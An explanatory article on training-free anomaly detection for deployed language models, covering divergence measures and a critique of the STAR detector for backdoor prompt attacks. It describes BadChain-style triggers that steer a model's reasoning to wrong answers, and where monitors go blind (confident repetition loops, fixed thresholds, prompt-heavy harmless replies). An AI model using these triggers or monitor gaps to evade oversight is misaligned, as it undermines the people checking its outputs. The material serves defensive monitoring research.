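# Training-free anomaly detection for deployed AI systems: divergence measures and the definition of normal behaviour

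## What is training-free anomaly detection of an AI system?

Anomaly detection is the search for data that differ from what is expected. Card companies use it to find fraud, and factories use it to find failing machines. The survey *Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) lists "outliers", "exceptions" and "surprises" among the other names for anomalies. In an AI system, the data are users' prompts, the model's responses, or the numbers the model computes in between. Many detectors are themselves models that have to be trained. A training-free detector instead computes how far new data lie from some reference and raises an alarm when the distance is large.

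A company that runs a language model as a help desk can test it before release for every failure its staff have thought of, but they cannot list every failure that might occur. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that such tests mostly happen in controlled settings, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. One reason they give for monitoring a system after release is to track "unforeseen outputs and drift". The company cannot search for a specific output it has not foreseen, so it searches for anything unusual. People who attended the institute's three workshops on the subject in 2025 asked how to establish a baseline and how large a deviation from it should prompt action. One of them found it unclear what the plan is once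 an anomaly is detected.

This idea has been used to monitor computer systems since at least 1987, when Dorothy Denning proposed a general model of intrusion detection. In her model, the system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, checks new log entries against it, updates it when necessary and reports departures from it. A thief with a stolen password can log in but may then open files that the owner never opens, and the system can detect this even if nobody described that kind of theft in advance. A general-purpose language model has no such settled pattern of activity because it serves many people with unrelated requests, and there is disagreement about what its profile should contain. Research on AI safety has also extended the idea from a model's inputs to its internal workings. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center, describes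 looking for outliers in how a model processes an input, even when the input itself looks ordinary.

### Score, reference and threshold

A detector needs a score that measures how unusual a case is, a reference to compare the case with, and a threshold above which it alerts the operator. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (2019) describes a complete detection system in much the same terms, and adds that the system must keep false alarms low while still catching most real anomalies.

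A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The logarithm of that probability is zero when the model is certain of a token and falls further below zero as the token becomes less likely. Suppose the help-desk operator saves 200 ordinary responses and computes the average log probability per token in each. These averages have a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which together form the reference. A new response averages −1.7, which is four standard deviations below the mean, so its score is four. If the operator has set the threshold at three, this response sets off the alarm.

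A response that averages −0.1 also scores four, in this case because the model gave its words much higher probabilities than usual. If the reference had instead been 200 responses saved from a poetry service, with averages spread widely around −1.6, the same formula would have given the response at −1.7 a score too low to stand out.

The operator can also compare a whole batch of responses with a reference set. The score is then often a divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and positive when they differ.

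### What an operator can observe

The text of prompts and responses is nearly always available. A detector must convert this text to numbers before it can compute a distance, for example by counting words, measuring length, or using a separate model to turn each response into a vector.

Log probabilities carry information that the text lacks, because the same sentence can be almost certain under the model in one context and very unlikely in another. However, Park, Park and colleagues (2026), whose method *STAR* uses only these probabilities, note that commercial models typically do not expose the full set, though many return the values for the few most likely tokens.

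*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that monitoring log probabilities can also miss a model that is stuck repeating itself with high confidence. One such monitor keeps a running total, adding at each token the log probability of the chosen token and the model's entropy at that point. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it equals the negative of the expected log probability. If the model samples from its own distribution, the two terms therefore cancel on average, and a total far from zero suggests a fault. But when a model repeats one passage with near-total confidence, both terms are close to zero at every token, so the total barely changes. On artificial token streams built to imitate healthy and faulty output, this monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops. The exact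 percentages are specific to the artificial streams, but the monitor would have the same weakness on a real model because it follows from the arithmetic.

A detector can also use a model's internal state. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the model's internal state there. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) studies two small open models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, in three variants each. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a single token produces 24 vectors to inspect. The paper's detector, LatentBiopsy, uses the vector at the last token of the prompt, so it can produce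 a score before the model starts its response. Reading these vectors requires running the model, so in practice only its provider can do it, or a user if the weights are public.

A "prediction residual" is the difference between the real value of an activation and the value a second system predicted for it. If the second system predicts that part of an activation will be (2, 5) and the real value is (2, 7), the prediction residual is (0, 2). Unlike the residual stream, which exists in any transformer, a prediction residual exists only after somebody has built a baseline that makes predictions.

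### Anomaly, drift and harm

Here, an anomaly is anything improbable under the chosen reference, whether or not it is harmful. For example, if a customer writes to the help desk in Latin, the message is an anomaly and the reply probably is too, though neither does any harm.

Drift is a change over time in a whole population of inputs, outputs or internal states. When the tax deadline approaches, for example, the help desk may receive three times as many questions about tax forms. Each question is ordinary, so a detector that scores them one at a time would flag none of them, even though this month's traffic clearly differs from last month's. A bizarre response can also occur without drift, since one among a million hardly shifts the population.

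Distance from a reference doesn't measure harm, which depends on consequences. If the help desk has quoted the wrong refund policy since it opened, the wrong answer is normal under any reference drawn from its records. Experiments can blur the difference between harmful and unusual because researchers often use harmful prompts as test anomalies. Llorente-Saguer's detector separates harmful prompts from everyday ones well, but the harmful prompts form a remarkably tight cluster, which he thinks is most likely because they all follow one narrow sentence template. If so, the detector may have picked up a style of phrasing that happens to go with harm in this collection.

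### How to measure a detector's mistakes

The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that a detector flags. At a rate of 5%, a help desk with 10,000 normal responses a day produces 500 false alarms a day. The operator can lower the rate by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more real anomalies.

Since every threshold gives a different pair of error rates, researchers often report a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Suppose two anomalies score 4 and 2, and three normal responses score 1, 1.5 and 3. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal response (the exception is 2 against 3), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random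 scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because the alarm also depends on where the threshold is set. Park and colleagues' method looks for backdoor attacks, in which an adversary hides a trigger in the prompt to steer the model's reasoning to a wrong answer. On school mathematics problems with the model Qwen3 8B, the method ranked examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9997, and a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate caught every attack. But at the single threshold of 8.5 that Park and colleagues had fixed for all models and attacks, the F1 score was only 0.61 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

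In another of their tests, with the larger Llama3.3 70B on a different set of mathematics problems, the ranking itself was weak at low false-positive rates. The method caught only 53% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, despite an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC was high because it counts performance at every false-positive rate, including rates that no operator would accept.

### What "training-free" removes and what it keeps

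A training-free anomaly detector uses no gradient training, which is the gradual adjustment of a network's parameters to reduce an error, and no labelled anomalies, which are examples someone has marked as bad. It may still compute simple statistics, such as means and spreads, from normal data. The term "training-free" applies only to the detector, since the language model it monitors has already been trained.

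Llorente-Saguer's LatentBiopsy is a good example. It runs 200 safe prompts, taken from a public collection of everyday instructions, through the model and records the internal state at one layer as a vector for each prompt. It finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, measures the angle between each vector and that direction, and fits a bell curve to the angles. A new prompt's score measures how improbable its angle is under that curve. None of these steps needs a gradient, and the preparation takes a few seconds on ordinary hardware.

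Someone still had to choose the layer and the 200 prompts that count as normal. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the evaluation data, which include 520 harmful prompts, so labelled anomalies influenced that choice and the method is less purely training-free than its label suggests. He argues that the choice matters little, since the AUROC varies by less than 0.08 across the 24 layers of each model, and he recommends selecting the layer on separate data in future work. His assessment seems fair, though 0.08 is not negligible when the reported values run from 0.937 to 0.964. He does not set a threshold, so these figures measure how well the score ranks prompts, not how well an alarm would perform.

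STAR, the method of Park and colleagues, uses no normal examples, but someone still had to set its constants: a threshold of 8.5, an allowance of 2.0 subtracted from the evidence at each token, and a rule to ignore the first ten tokens.

### The range of references

Training-free methods differ most in what they use as a reference. The table is ordered by how much an operator must supply, from least to most, and ends with the trained baseline that these methods are meant to avoid.

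| Reference | What the operator needs | What the comparison takes as normal |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model itself | The model's own probabilities | Whatever the model itself finds probable |
| A few hundred normal examples | Examples that somebody has judged normal | Anything that resembles those examples |
| An earlier sample of the same system | Records from a past period | The mix of behaviour in that period |
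| A second model | Another model that the operator trusts | What that model would do with the same input |
| A trained model of normal behaviour | A stock of normal data and a training run | Whatever the trained model predicts or reconstructs well |

Every cell in the right-hand column is filled. STAR belongs in the top row, and its reference is the same language model without the prompt. It measures how much more likely the prompt makes each step of the reasoning. The operator doesn't have to collect any examples, but the method assumes that honest prompts do not raise these probabilities as steeply or as persistently as malicious ones do.

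An earlier sample of the system's behaviour is a suitable baseline for an operator who wants to know whether the system has changed. Rao and colleagues list detecting such drift among the barriers that practitioners still face. The method misses faults that were already present in the earlier period, because they don't show up as changes.

Comparing a model with a second one assumes that the second model is sound, and sometimes no suitable one exists. Park and colleagues make this objection to CleanGen, an earlier defence that compares a possibly poisoned model with a clean one. When the attack is in the prompt, the model's parameters are unchanged, so there is no separate clean version to compare it with.

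Methods lower in the table require more investment from the operator, but they may not detect anomalies better. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested both a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal activations and rebuild them, and the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only the mean and spread of the normal activations, on language models with backdoors. Both detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 once the model had thoroughly learned a backdoor with a simple trigger, but fell to nearly chance on a backdoor with a more complex trigger that depended on context.

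## How does a divergence measure compare two distributions?

A divergence takes two probability distributions and returns one number. Suppose the help-desk model has written "Your refund request is" and only two tokens can follow, "approved" and "denied". The model gave them probabilities q = (0.9, 0.1) during the reference period and gives them p = (0.5, 0.5) today. Several formulas measure how far p is from q, and they differ in the input they need and in the changes they weight most heavily.

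### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible token x. Each term is the log ratio of the token's two probabilities, weighted by how often p produces that token. In the example this gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A single term can be negative but the total cannot.

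Swapping the arguments gives KL(q‖p) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. The probability of "denied" differs by a factor of five between the distributions in both calculations, but that ratio has a weight of 0.5 in the first and only 0.1 in the second. With today's behaviour as p, KL(p‖q) therefore responds most to things the model does now but used to do rarely, while KL(q‖p) responds most to things it used to do but has stopped doing. An operator looking for new behaviour would usually want KL(p‖q).

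This sensitivity becomes a problem when the reference probability is very small. If q is zero for a token that has positive probability under p, the ratio's denominator is zero and KL(p‖q) is infinite. Language models rarely assign a token a probability of exactly zero, but they often assign one in a billion, and a reference built by counting past outputs assigns zero to anything that never occurred. The table keeps p at (0.5, 0.5) and lowers the reference probability of "denied". Its last two columns show the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence and the total variation, both explained below.

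| Reference probability of "denied" | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | JS | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

In both the second and third rows, "denied" was very rare and is now common. For the operator, these are nearly the same event, but KL(p‖q) more than doubles between them.

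### Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation

Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced measures that stay finite in such cases. The JS divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

In the example, m is (0.7, 0.3), the two KL divergences are 0.09 and 0.12, and their mean is 0.10 nats. Since m is at least half of p and half of q, no ratio in the formula can exceed 2. JS therefore never exceeds ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 if the logarithms have base 2. It reaches this maximum only when the two distributions have no token in common. JS is also symmetric, so the operator doesn't have to choose a direction.

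When two distributions are close, JS is roughly a quarter of the KL divergence in either direction, and the two measures rank cases almost identically. They differ on tokens that are plausible under one distribution and almost impossible under the other. A token with a probability of 2% under p and one in a billion under q adds 0.34 nats to KL(p‖q) but only 0.007 to JS. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses JS for this reason. It compares a model's next-token distributions under prompts with and without a user's identity, and the first token of a culturally specific film title may be likely under one prompt and very unlikely under the other.

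Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here the total variation (TV) is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. If somebody draws one token from p or q with equal chance, the best possible guess about its source is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 70% here. Total variation measures absolute differences rather than ratios, so a rise from 0 to 1% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

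A large total variation guarantees a large KL divergence, because KL is always at least 2 × TV² (0.32 in the example). But a large KL divergence doesn't guarantee a large total variation, as the table shows. JS stays much closer to total variation. In *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions*, Corander, Remes and Koski derive upper and lower bounds on JS from the squared total variation.

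### Exact values and estimates

All of these values can be computed exactly for a single next token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a program with both sets of probabilities only has to add up 128,256 terms.

The distribution of whole responses is far too large for that, with about 10^1277 possible sequences of 250 Llama 3 tokens. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual alternative of sampling some responses from p and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under p and q. The average is correct in the long run but noisy. In the two-token example, the true value is 0.51, but half of all single draws would give an estimate of −0.59, which is impossible for a KL divergence, and the other half would give +1.61.

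The improved estimator computes the exact next-token KL divergence at every position of each sampled response and adds these up. It is never negative, and it provably varies no more than the simple average. In a test comparing a GPT-2 model before and after further training to write positive film reviews, the KL divergence was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the improved estimator had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the simple average. Another estimator, common in software for training language models, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It was unstable because a few sampled reviews were far more probable under the original model than under the retrained one.

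All of these estimators need the probability of each response under both models. An operator who has only text cannot supply it, and no formula gives the probability of internal activations. In both cases, the operator can only compare two collections of samples.

### Samples with thousands of dimensions

A histogram estimates a distribution from samples by dividing the space into cells and counting the samples in each. For activations of 1,024 numbers, splitting each coordinate's range in two produces 2^1024 cells, almost all of them empty.

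Measuring the distances between samples avoids the cells, but a shift in one coordinate is still hard to detect among many. Suppose the 1,024 coordinates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Two normal activations then typically lie 45.25 apart, give or take 1. If a fault shifts one coordinate by two standard deviations, the typical distance between a normal activation and a faulty one is 45.30. The same shift would be easy to notice with only that coordinate.

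Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, studied tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They show that a test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real difference, falls polynomially as dimensions are added, provided the extra dimensions do not also make the distributions easier to tell apart. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, add that the kinds of difference a test can detect depend on how fast the sample grows relative to the dimension. An operator with too few samples may thus miss some kinds of change altogether. Three methods are commonly used to reduce this problem, but each makes some kinds of difference undetectable.

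**A kernel.** A kernel k is a function that scores how similar two items are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each sample with similarity between the samples:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E means the average. Many authors call this quantity the squared MMD. If k is 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise, two draws from p = (0.5, 0.5) match half the time, two draws from q = (0.9, 0.1) match 82% of the time, and one draw from each matches half the time. The MMD is therefore 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. Computing it requires only samples, and because it uses averages, one strange response among thousands hardly changes it.

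The kernel determines which differences count. The identical-or-not kernel can in principle detect any difference, but long responses almost never repeat word for word, so a small sample may contain no matches. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. "The refund takes five days" and "The refund takes ten days" agree in four positions out of five. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested this kernel on language models compressed to a lower numerical precision or modified to watermark their output, using 25 prompts, ten responses per prompt and a false-positive rate of 5%. Median power was 77.4%, higher than with any other test they tried.

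This kernel has weaknesses too. Adding "Normally" to the start of one of those sentences shifts every later word by one position and removes all the matches, though the meaning hardly changes. The test also had much less power against the mildest compression, to 16-bit numbers.

The operator can use a projection, which reduces each activation to one number or a few. LatentBiopsy, for example, uses an angle, and 200 prompts are plenty for fitting a bell curve to a single number. But two very different activations at the same angle receive the same score.

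**A Gaussian assumption.** If normal activations follow a multivariate bell curve, their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ describe them completely. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x from the mean is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

With one coordinate, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean, the score the help-desk operator used for average log probabilities. With two independent coordinates whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, a departure of 5 units scores 5 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The distance is most sensitive to small departures in directions where normal activations vary little, whereas a kernel based on ordinary distance gives most weight to the coordinates with the largest values.

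The Gaussian assumption also makes the KL divergence computable. For two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix, KL is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means. But if normal activations form two separate clusters, a point midway between them has a distance of zero from the overall mean, even though no normal example lies near it.

The assumption still doesn't remove the need for data. A covariance matrix for 1,024 coordinates contains 524,800 distinct numbers. With 200 examples, there are at least 825 directions in which the sample doesn't vary, so Σ has no inverse. The operator must then add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ or first project the activations onto fewer directions, and either choice affects the scores.

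### When an API returns only the top few tokens

Calculating the exact divergence between two next-token distributions requires the full distributions, which few services provide. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

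One common response is to rescale the available probabilities so that they add up to 1, then compute a divergence on those tokens alone. This can hide a difference between the distributions, as *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows with an example. The paper is about distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, but the arithmetic applies equally to monitoring. In the example, two models share a vocabulary of twelve tokens. One gives the top four tokens 80% of the probability and the other gives them 40%, divided among the four in the same proportions. After rescaling, the two distributions are identical and the KL divergence is zero, whereas the divergence over all twelve tokens is 0.335 nats.

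An operator can avoid this error by adding up the probabilities the API returns and assigning the remainder to one extra outcome called "other". This works because an API's log probabilities are normally not rescaled. In the twelve-token example, it recovers the full 0.335 nats because the eight remaining tokens also keep their proportions. The operator still does not know how the remainder is divided among the tokens grouped as "other". The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses a similar split in distillation, with one term for the total probability on the top tokens and another for how that probability is divided among them.

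How much the unlisted tokens matter depends on the measure. If they hold 2% of the probability under both distributions, the unknown division of that 2% among them can add at most 0.014 nats to JS, but it can add any amount to KL, because the ratio between a single token's two probabilities can be arbitrarily large. The unlisted share is often small. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that 16 tokens hold most of the probability on average. The share will be larger where the model is unsure of the next token, and an operator may care about those places in particular.

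Recovering the full distribution would take far more values. Khanbayov and Kurban tested seven open models and found that recovery required the model's output weights and one more log probability than there are numbers in the model's internal state. For Qwen3-8B, that is 4,097 log probabilities.

When a token is listed in one response but not the other, Chauvin and colleagues assign it the lowest log probability in the response that lacks it. The true value can only be the same or lower, so a token that has become almost impossible may appear only slightly less likely. They also found that GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the same one-letter prompt fluctuated over two weeks. One cause of this is that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the result. A divergence computed from an API will therefore rarely be exactly zero, even if nobody has changed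 the model.

### The second argument

All of these measures take two arguments. Even the Mahalanobis distance, which scores a single activation, takes the mean and covariance of the normal data as its second argument. A divergence "without a baseline" therefore still has a second argument, but one that is easy to obtain.

The uniform distribution gives every token the same probability, so using it as the reference requires no data. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) measures the KL divergence of a model's next-token distribution from uniform. This equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy, so it measures the model's confidence. In the refund example p is uniform, so KL(q‖p) = 0.37 is ln 2 minus the entropy of q (0.69 − 0.33, which differs slightly because of rounding). *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) makes the same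 comparison for attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. In both cases the operator must still decide how much concentration is normal.

The second distribution can also come from the model itself. *SAKED* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, uses the model's output layer to turn the internal state at each layer into next-token probabilities, a technique known as the logit lens. It then computes the JS divergence between the probabilities from neighbouring layers, assuming that a sound answer develops steadily from layer to layer.

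### An experiment in which JS worked and KL did not

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge*, get the second distribution by rewording the question. Their system answers factual questions and looks up documents when the model seems likely to hallucinate, or invent an answer. The model first rewrites each question, keeping the meaning but changing the syntax. The system then computes the JS divergence between the model's distributions for the two versions at each layer, and flags a hallucination if the divergence exceeds a threshold. The reference is the model's own response to the other wording, which assumes that a model that knows the answer will process both versions similarly.

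They report that JS rose sharply in intermediate layers, roughly 15 to 25, when the model hallucinated, and stayed low when it didn't. KL was high in those layers in both cases, so it could not distinguish the two. They attribute the high KL values to the intermediate layers' sensitivity to grammar. Rewording a question changes some small probabilities by large factors even when the model knows the answer, and KL magnifies those changes. This explanation is consistent with how the two measures are calculated.

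However, the evidence for it is thin, consisting of plots and two example questions. The model correctly answered "Damascus" to both wordings of a question about where the father of Yazid III died. When asked where the director of the film *Akcja pod Arsenałem* had studied, it answered "University of Warsaw" to one wording and "Poland" to the other, but the correct answer was the National Film School in Łódź. Sui and colleagues give no AUROC or detection rate for either measure. They tested the JS detector as part of the full system, which gave exact answers to 54.5% of a set of trivia questions, compared with 52.9% without the detector and 55.4% with a trained detector in its place. This supports the JS detector as a component but doesn't compare it with KL.

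A more serious problem is that Sui and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0, although their own appendix states that JS lies between 0 and 1. With base-2 logarithms JS can equal 1.0 but never exceed it, and with natural logarithms it cannot go above 0.69. A detector that followed the published formula and rule would therefore never raise an alarm. Yet the system appears to look up documents, because its scores are well above those of the same model without retrieval. The code may therefore compute something other than the published formula, such as a sum over several tokens. If so, the plots may not compare standard JS with standard KL either, and an operator using the method would have to set a new threshold and repeat the comparison.

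## Can a response be flagged with no examples of normal behaviour?

On the day a help desk opens, its operator has no saved responses to use as a reference. A detector can still score a response by comparing the model with itself, for example with and without the prompt, at adjacent layers, or on an input and an altered copy. These scores can rank responses from least to most unusual. Turning them into an alarm with a known false-positive rate is much harder, and the published results for STAR, the method of Park and colleagues, show why.

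### How STAR scores a reply

BadChain, a prompt attack that STAR looks for, adds worked examples in which the reasoning goes wrong after an odd phrase such as "Sesquipedalian symphony". In one example, a problem about planting trees has the answer 6, but the reasoning then multiplies it by 2.1 to get 12.6. When the phrase appears in the real question, the model imitates the extra step. The reply reads fluently, so a filter for garbled text may miss it. However, the model would rarely write that step without the malicious prompt, and STAR measures how much more likely the prompt makes it.

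For each token of the reply, STAR takes two probabilities from the same model:

s = ln P(token | prompt, earlier tokens) − ln P(token | earlier tokens)

The first is available from generating the reply. The second requires one more pass through the model after the reply is complete, with the prompt removed. STAR then keeps a running total:

g = max(0, previous g + s − k)

Here k is the allowance of 2.0, and g stays at zero for the first ten tokens because, without the prompt, the model has too little text to give stable probabilities.

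The table shows four tokens from the middle of an attacked reply. The probabilities are invented, and "2.1" counts as a single token for simplicity.

| Token | Probability with the prompt | Probability without it | s | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0 |
| × | 0.8 | 0.004 | 5.30 | 3.30 |
| 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.0003 | 8.01 | 9.30 |
| = | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 7.40 |

The prompt makes "6" three times as likely, which doesn't raise the total, because a token raises it only if the prompt makes that token more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The total passes the alarm threshold of 8.5 at "2.1". After the allowance, "×" contributes 3.30 and "2.1" contributes 6.01, so neither would have set off the alarm alone. The equals sign is predictable with or without the prompt, so the total then starts to fall.

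### What the running total measures

Without the allowance and the reset to zero, the total would be the log ratio of the whole reply's probability with the prompt (distribution Q) to its probability without it (distribution P). The model generated the reply with the prompt, so the reply is a sample from Q, and its log ratio is a noisy estimate of KL(Q‖P), the average over many such replies. Park and colleagues instead write the divergence as KL(P‖Q), but estimating that would require replies generated without the prompt. With the allowance and the reset, g is the largest amount by which the summed log ratio of any run of tokens ending at the current one has exceeded k per token.

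This way of adding up evidence is called CUSUM (cumulative sum), and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) credits it to Page. It is designed to detect quickly, and with few false alarms, when observations switch from one distribution to another at an unknown time. In the standard version, s is the log ratio of an observation's probability under the post-change distribution to its probability under the pre-change distribution. Normal observations come from the pre-change distribution, so s is negative on average and the total stays near zero. After the change, s is positive on average and the total climbs.

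The standard version also has a guarantee about false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, states that a threshold of ln γ gives an expected time of at least γ observations before a false alarm. A threshold of 8.5 would then give an expected time of at least 4,900 tokens. But the guarantee holds only relative to a "no-change" distribution, which somebody has to specify.

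STAR does not satisfy that condition. A harmless reply also comes from the model with its prompt, the distribution in the numerator. The average of s is therefore a KL divergence, which is never negative, so without the allowance k the sum would tend to climb on any prompt that influences the reply. By setting k to 2.0, STAR treats a reply as normal if the prompt contributes less than about two nats per token, apart from short bursts. The formula uses no data from ordinary prompts, so this limit is an assumption about them.

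### Near-perfect ranking and a poor threshold

Park and colleagues tested Llama3 8B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Llama3.3 70B on five sets of reasoning problems. Two sets contain school mathematics, and the other three contain multiple-choice questions about common sense, yes-or-no questions that take several steps, and a task of joining the last letters of words. Two of the three attacks were versions of BadChain, one triggered by a rare phrase and the other by a string of symbols. The third attack added a rule to the system instructions, such as multiplying the final answer by 2.1 whenever the question contains "cf". They ran each attack 500 times.

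On the two 8B models, the AUROC was at least 0.988 in all 30 combinations of attack and dataset. Some of these results depended on adding up the evidence. On Llama3 8B, scoring single tokens instead reduced the share of BadChain attacks caught on the common-sense questions from 100% to 0.6%, at a 5% false-positive rate. STAR was also faster on that model than Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks whether the model's reasoning is consistent. STAR took 0.21 seconds per mathematics reply and Chain-of-Scrutiny took 1.15 seconds.

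STAR's results on other models were less uniform. On Qwen3 32B, its AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.85 for the two BadChain attacks on the letter task. On one mathematics test, STAR caught only 53% of attacks against Llama3.3 70B, while Chain-of-Scrutiny caught all of them. A fifth model, Ministral 8B, appears only in a table about STAR's components, where the AUROC was about 0.75 on both sets of mathematics problems.

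Some of the published figures for Llama3.3 70B cannot be right. STAR's AUROC on the yes-or-no questions is listed as 0.83, but STAR caught 99% of those attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.94. The AUROC listed next to it, for the letter task, is too high for the share of attacks caught on that task, so the two AUROCs are probably swapped.

STAR's F1 score of 0.61 with Qwen3 8B comes from the system-instruction attack, where it could catch every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%. When a detector ranks cases this well, only one kind of error can be common at any threshold. At the threshold used for the F1 score, STAR therefore either caught every attack and about 56% of its alarms were false, or raised almost no false alarms and missed about 56% of the attacks.

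The appendix doesn't make clear which of these happened. For the same case, it lists a balanced accuracy of 0.30 (the average of the shares of attacks and normal replies that STAR classified correctly) and a Matthews correlation of 0.31. The two figures are inconsistent, because the Matthews correlation is always negative when balanced accuracy is below 0.5. The appendix also mentions a default threshold of 0.5, whereas the main text gives 8.5.

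Park and colleagues do not say how they chose the allowance, the threshold or the ten-token rule. They attribute the low scores in this group of tests to the threshold and say a simple adjustment would fix the problem. The near-perfect ranking supports this explanation, since some threshold must separate the two groups almost completely. But to find that threshold, the operator needs replies from the same model on the same kind of task, including some known to be normal. STAR can therefore rank replies without normal examples, but needs them to raise alarms at a known false-positive rate.

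### Harmless replies that depend heavily on the prompt

A large s means the prompt strongly influenced a token, and many harmless replies contain such tokens. Suppose a customer with a rare surname writes to the help desk, and the name first appears in the reply after the tenth token. The name's three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99 given the prompt, and 0.00001, 0.01 and 0.2 without it. Starting from zero, the total reaches 9.46 at the first of these tokens and sets off the alarm. A second use of the name would add little, because the model could copy it from earlier in the reply.

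Order numbers cause the same problem, and how much they add to the total depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Each digit of a random 12-digit number is about ten times as likely with the prompt as without it. If every digit is its own token, the number adds 12 × (2.3 − 2) = 3.6. If the model groups digits in threes, the same number adds 4 × (6.9 − 2) = 19.6. A fixed threshold could therefore flag this reply from the second model but not from the first.

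An operator's own rules can also look like attacks. A shop might tell its help desk to multiply the final price by 0.9 whenever an order contains a discount code. This has the same form as the instruction to multiply an answer by 2.1 when a question contains "cf", and it would affect the probabilities in much the same way. STAR measures only how strongly a prompt steers the reply, so it can't show whether the operator wanted that steering.

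Park and colleagues do not say how many harmless replies they used, or whether the prompts for those replies contained worked examples or system instructions without a trigger. The high AUROCs show that harmless replies to these five kinds of problem usually scored below attacks. Replies to mathematics problems repeat names and numbers from the question, so the tests include some copying. But none of the five tasks requires the model to quote a letter, translate a document or edit a customer's code, so the tests provide little evidence about the false-positive rate on such work.

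The letter task is the closest to a test of copying, because the model has to repeat words from the question. With the ten-token rule, the AUROC for the symbol version of BadChain was 0.9998 on Llama3 8B and 1.0 on Qwen3 8B. Without the rule, it fell to 0.07 and 0.009, so harmless replies almost always scored higher than attacked ones. The researchers attribute this to unstable probabilities at the start of a reply. Copied names may contribute, since a reply that begins 'The last letter of "Elon"' has a name within its first ten tokens. However, attacked replies copy names too, so copying alone can't explain why the harmless ones scored higher.

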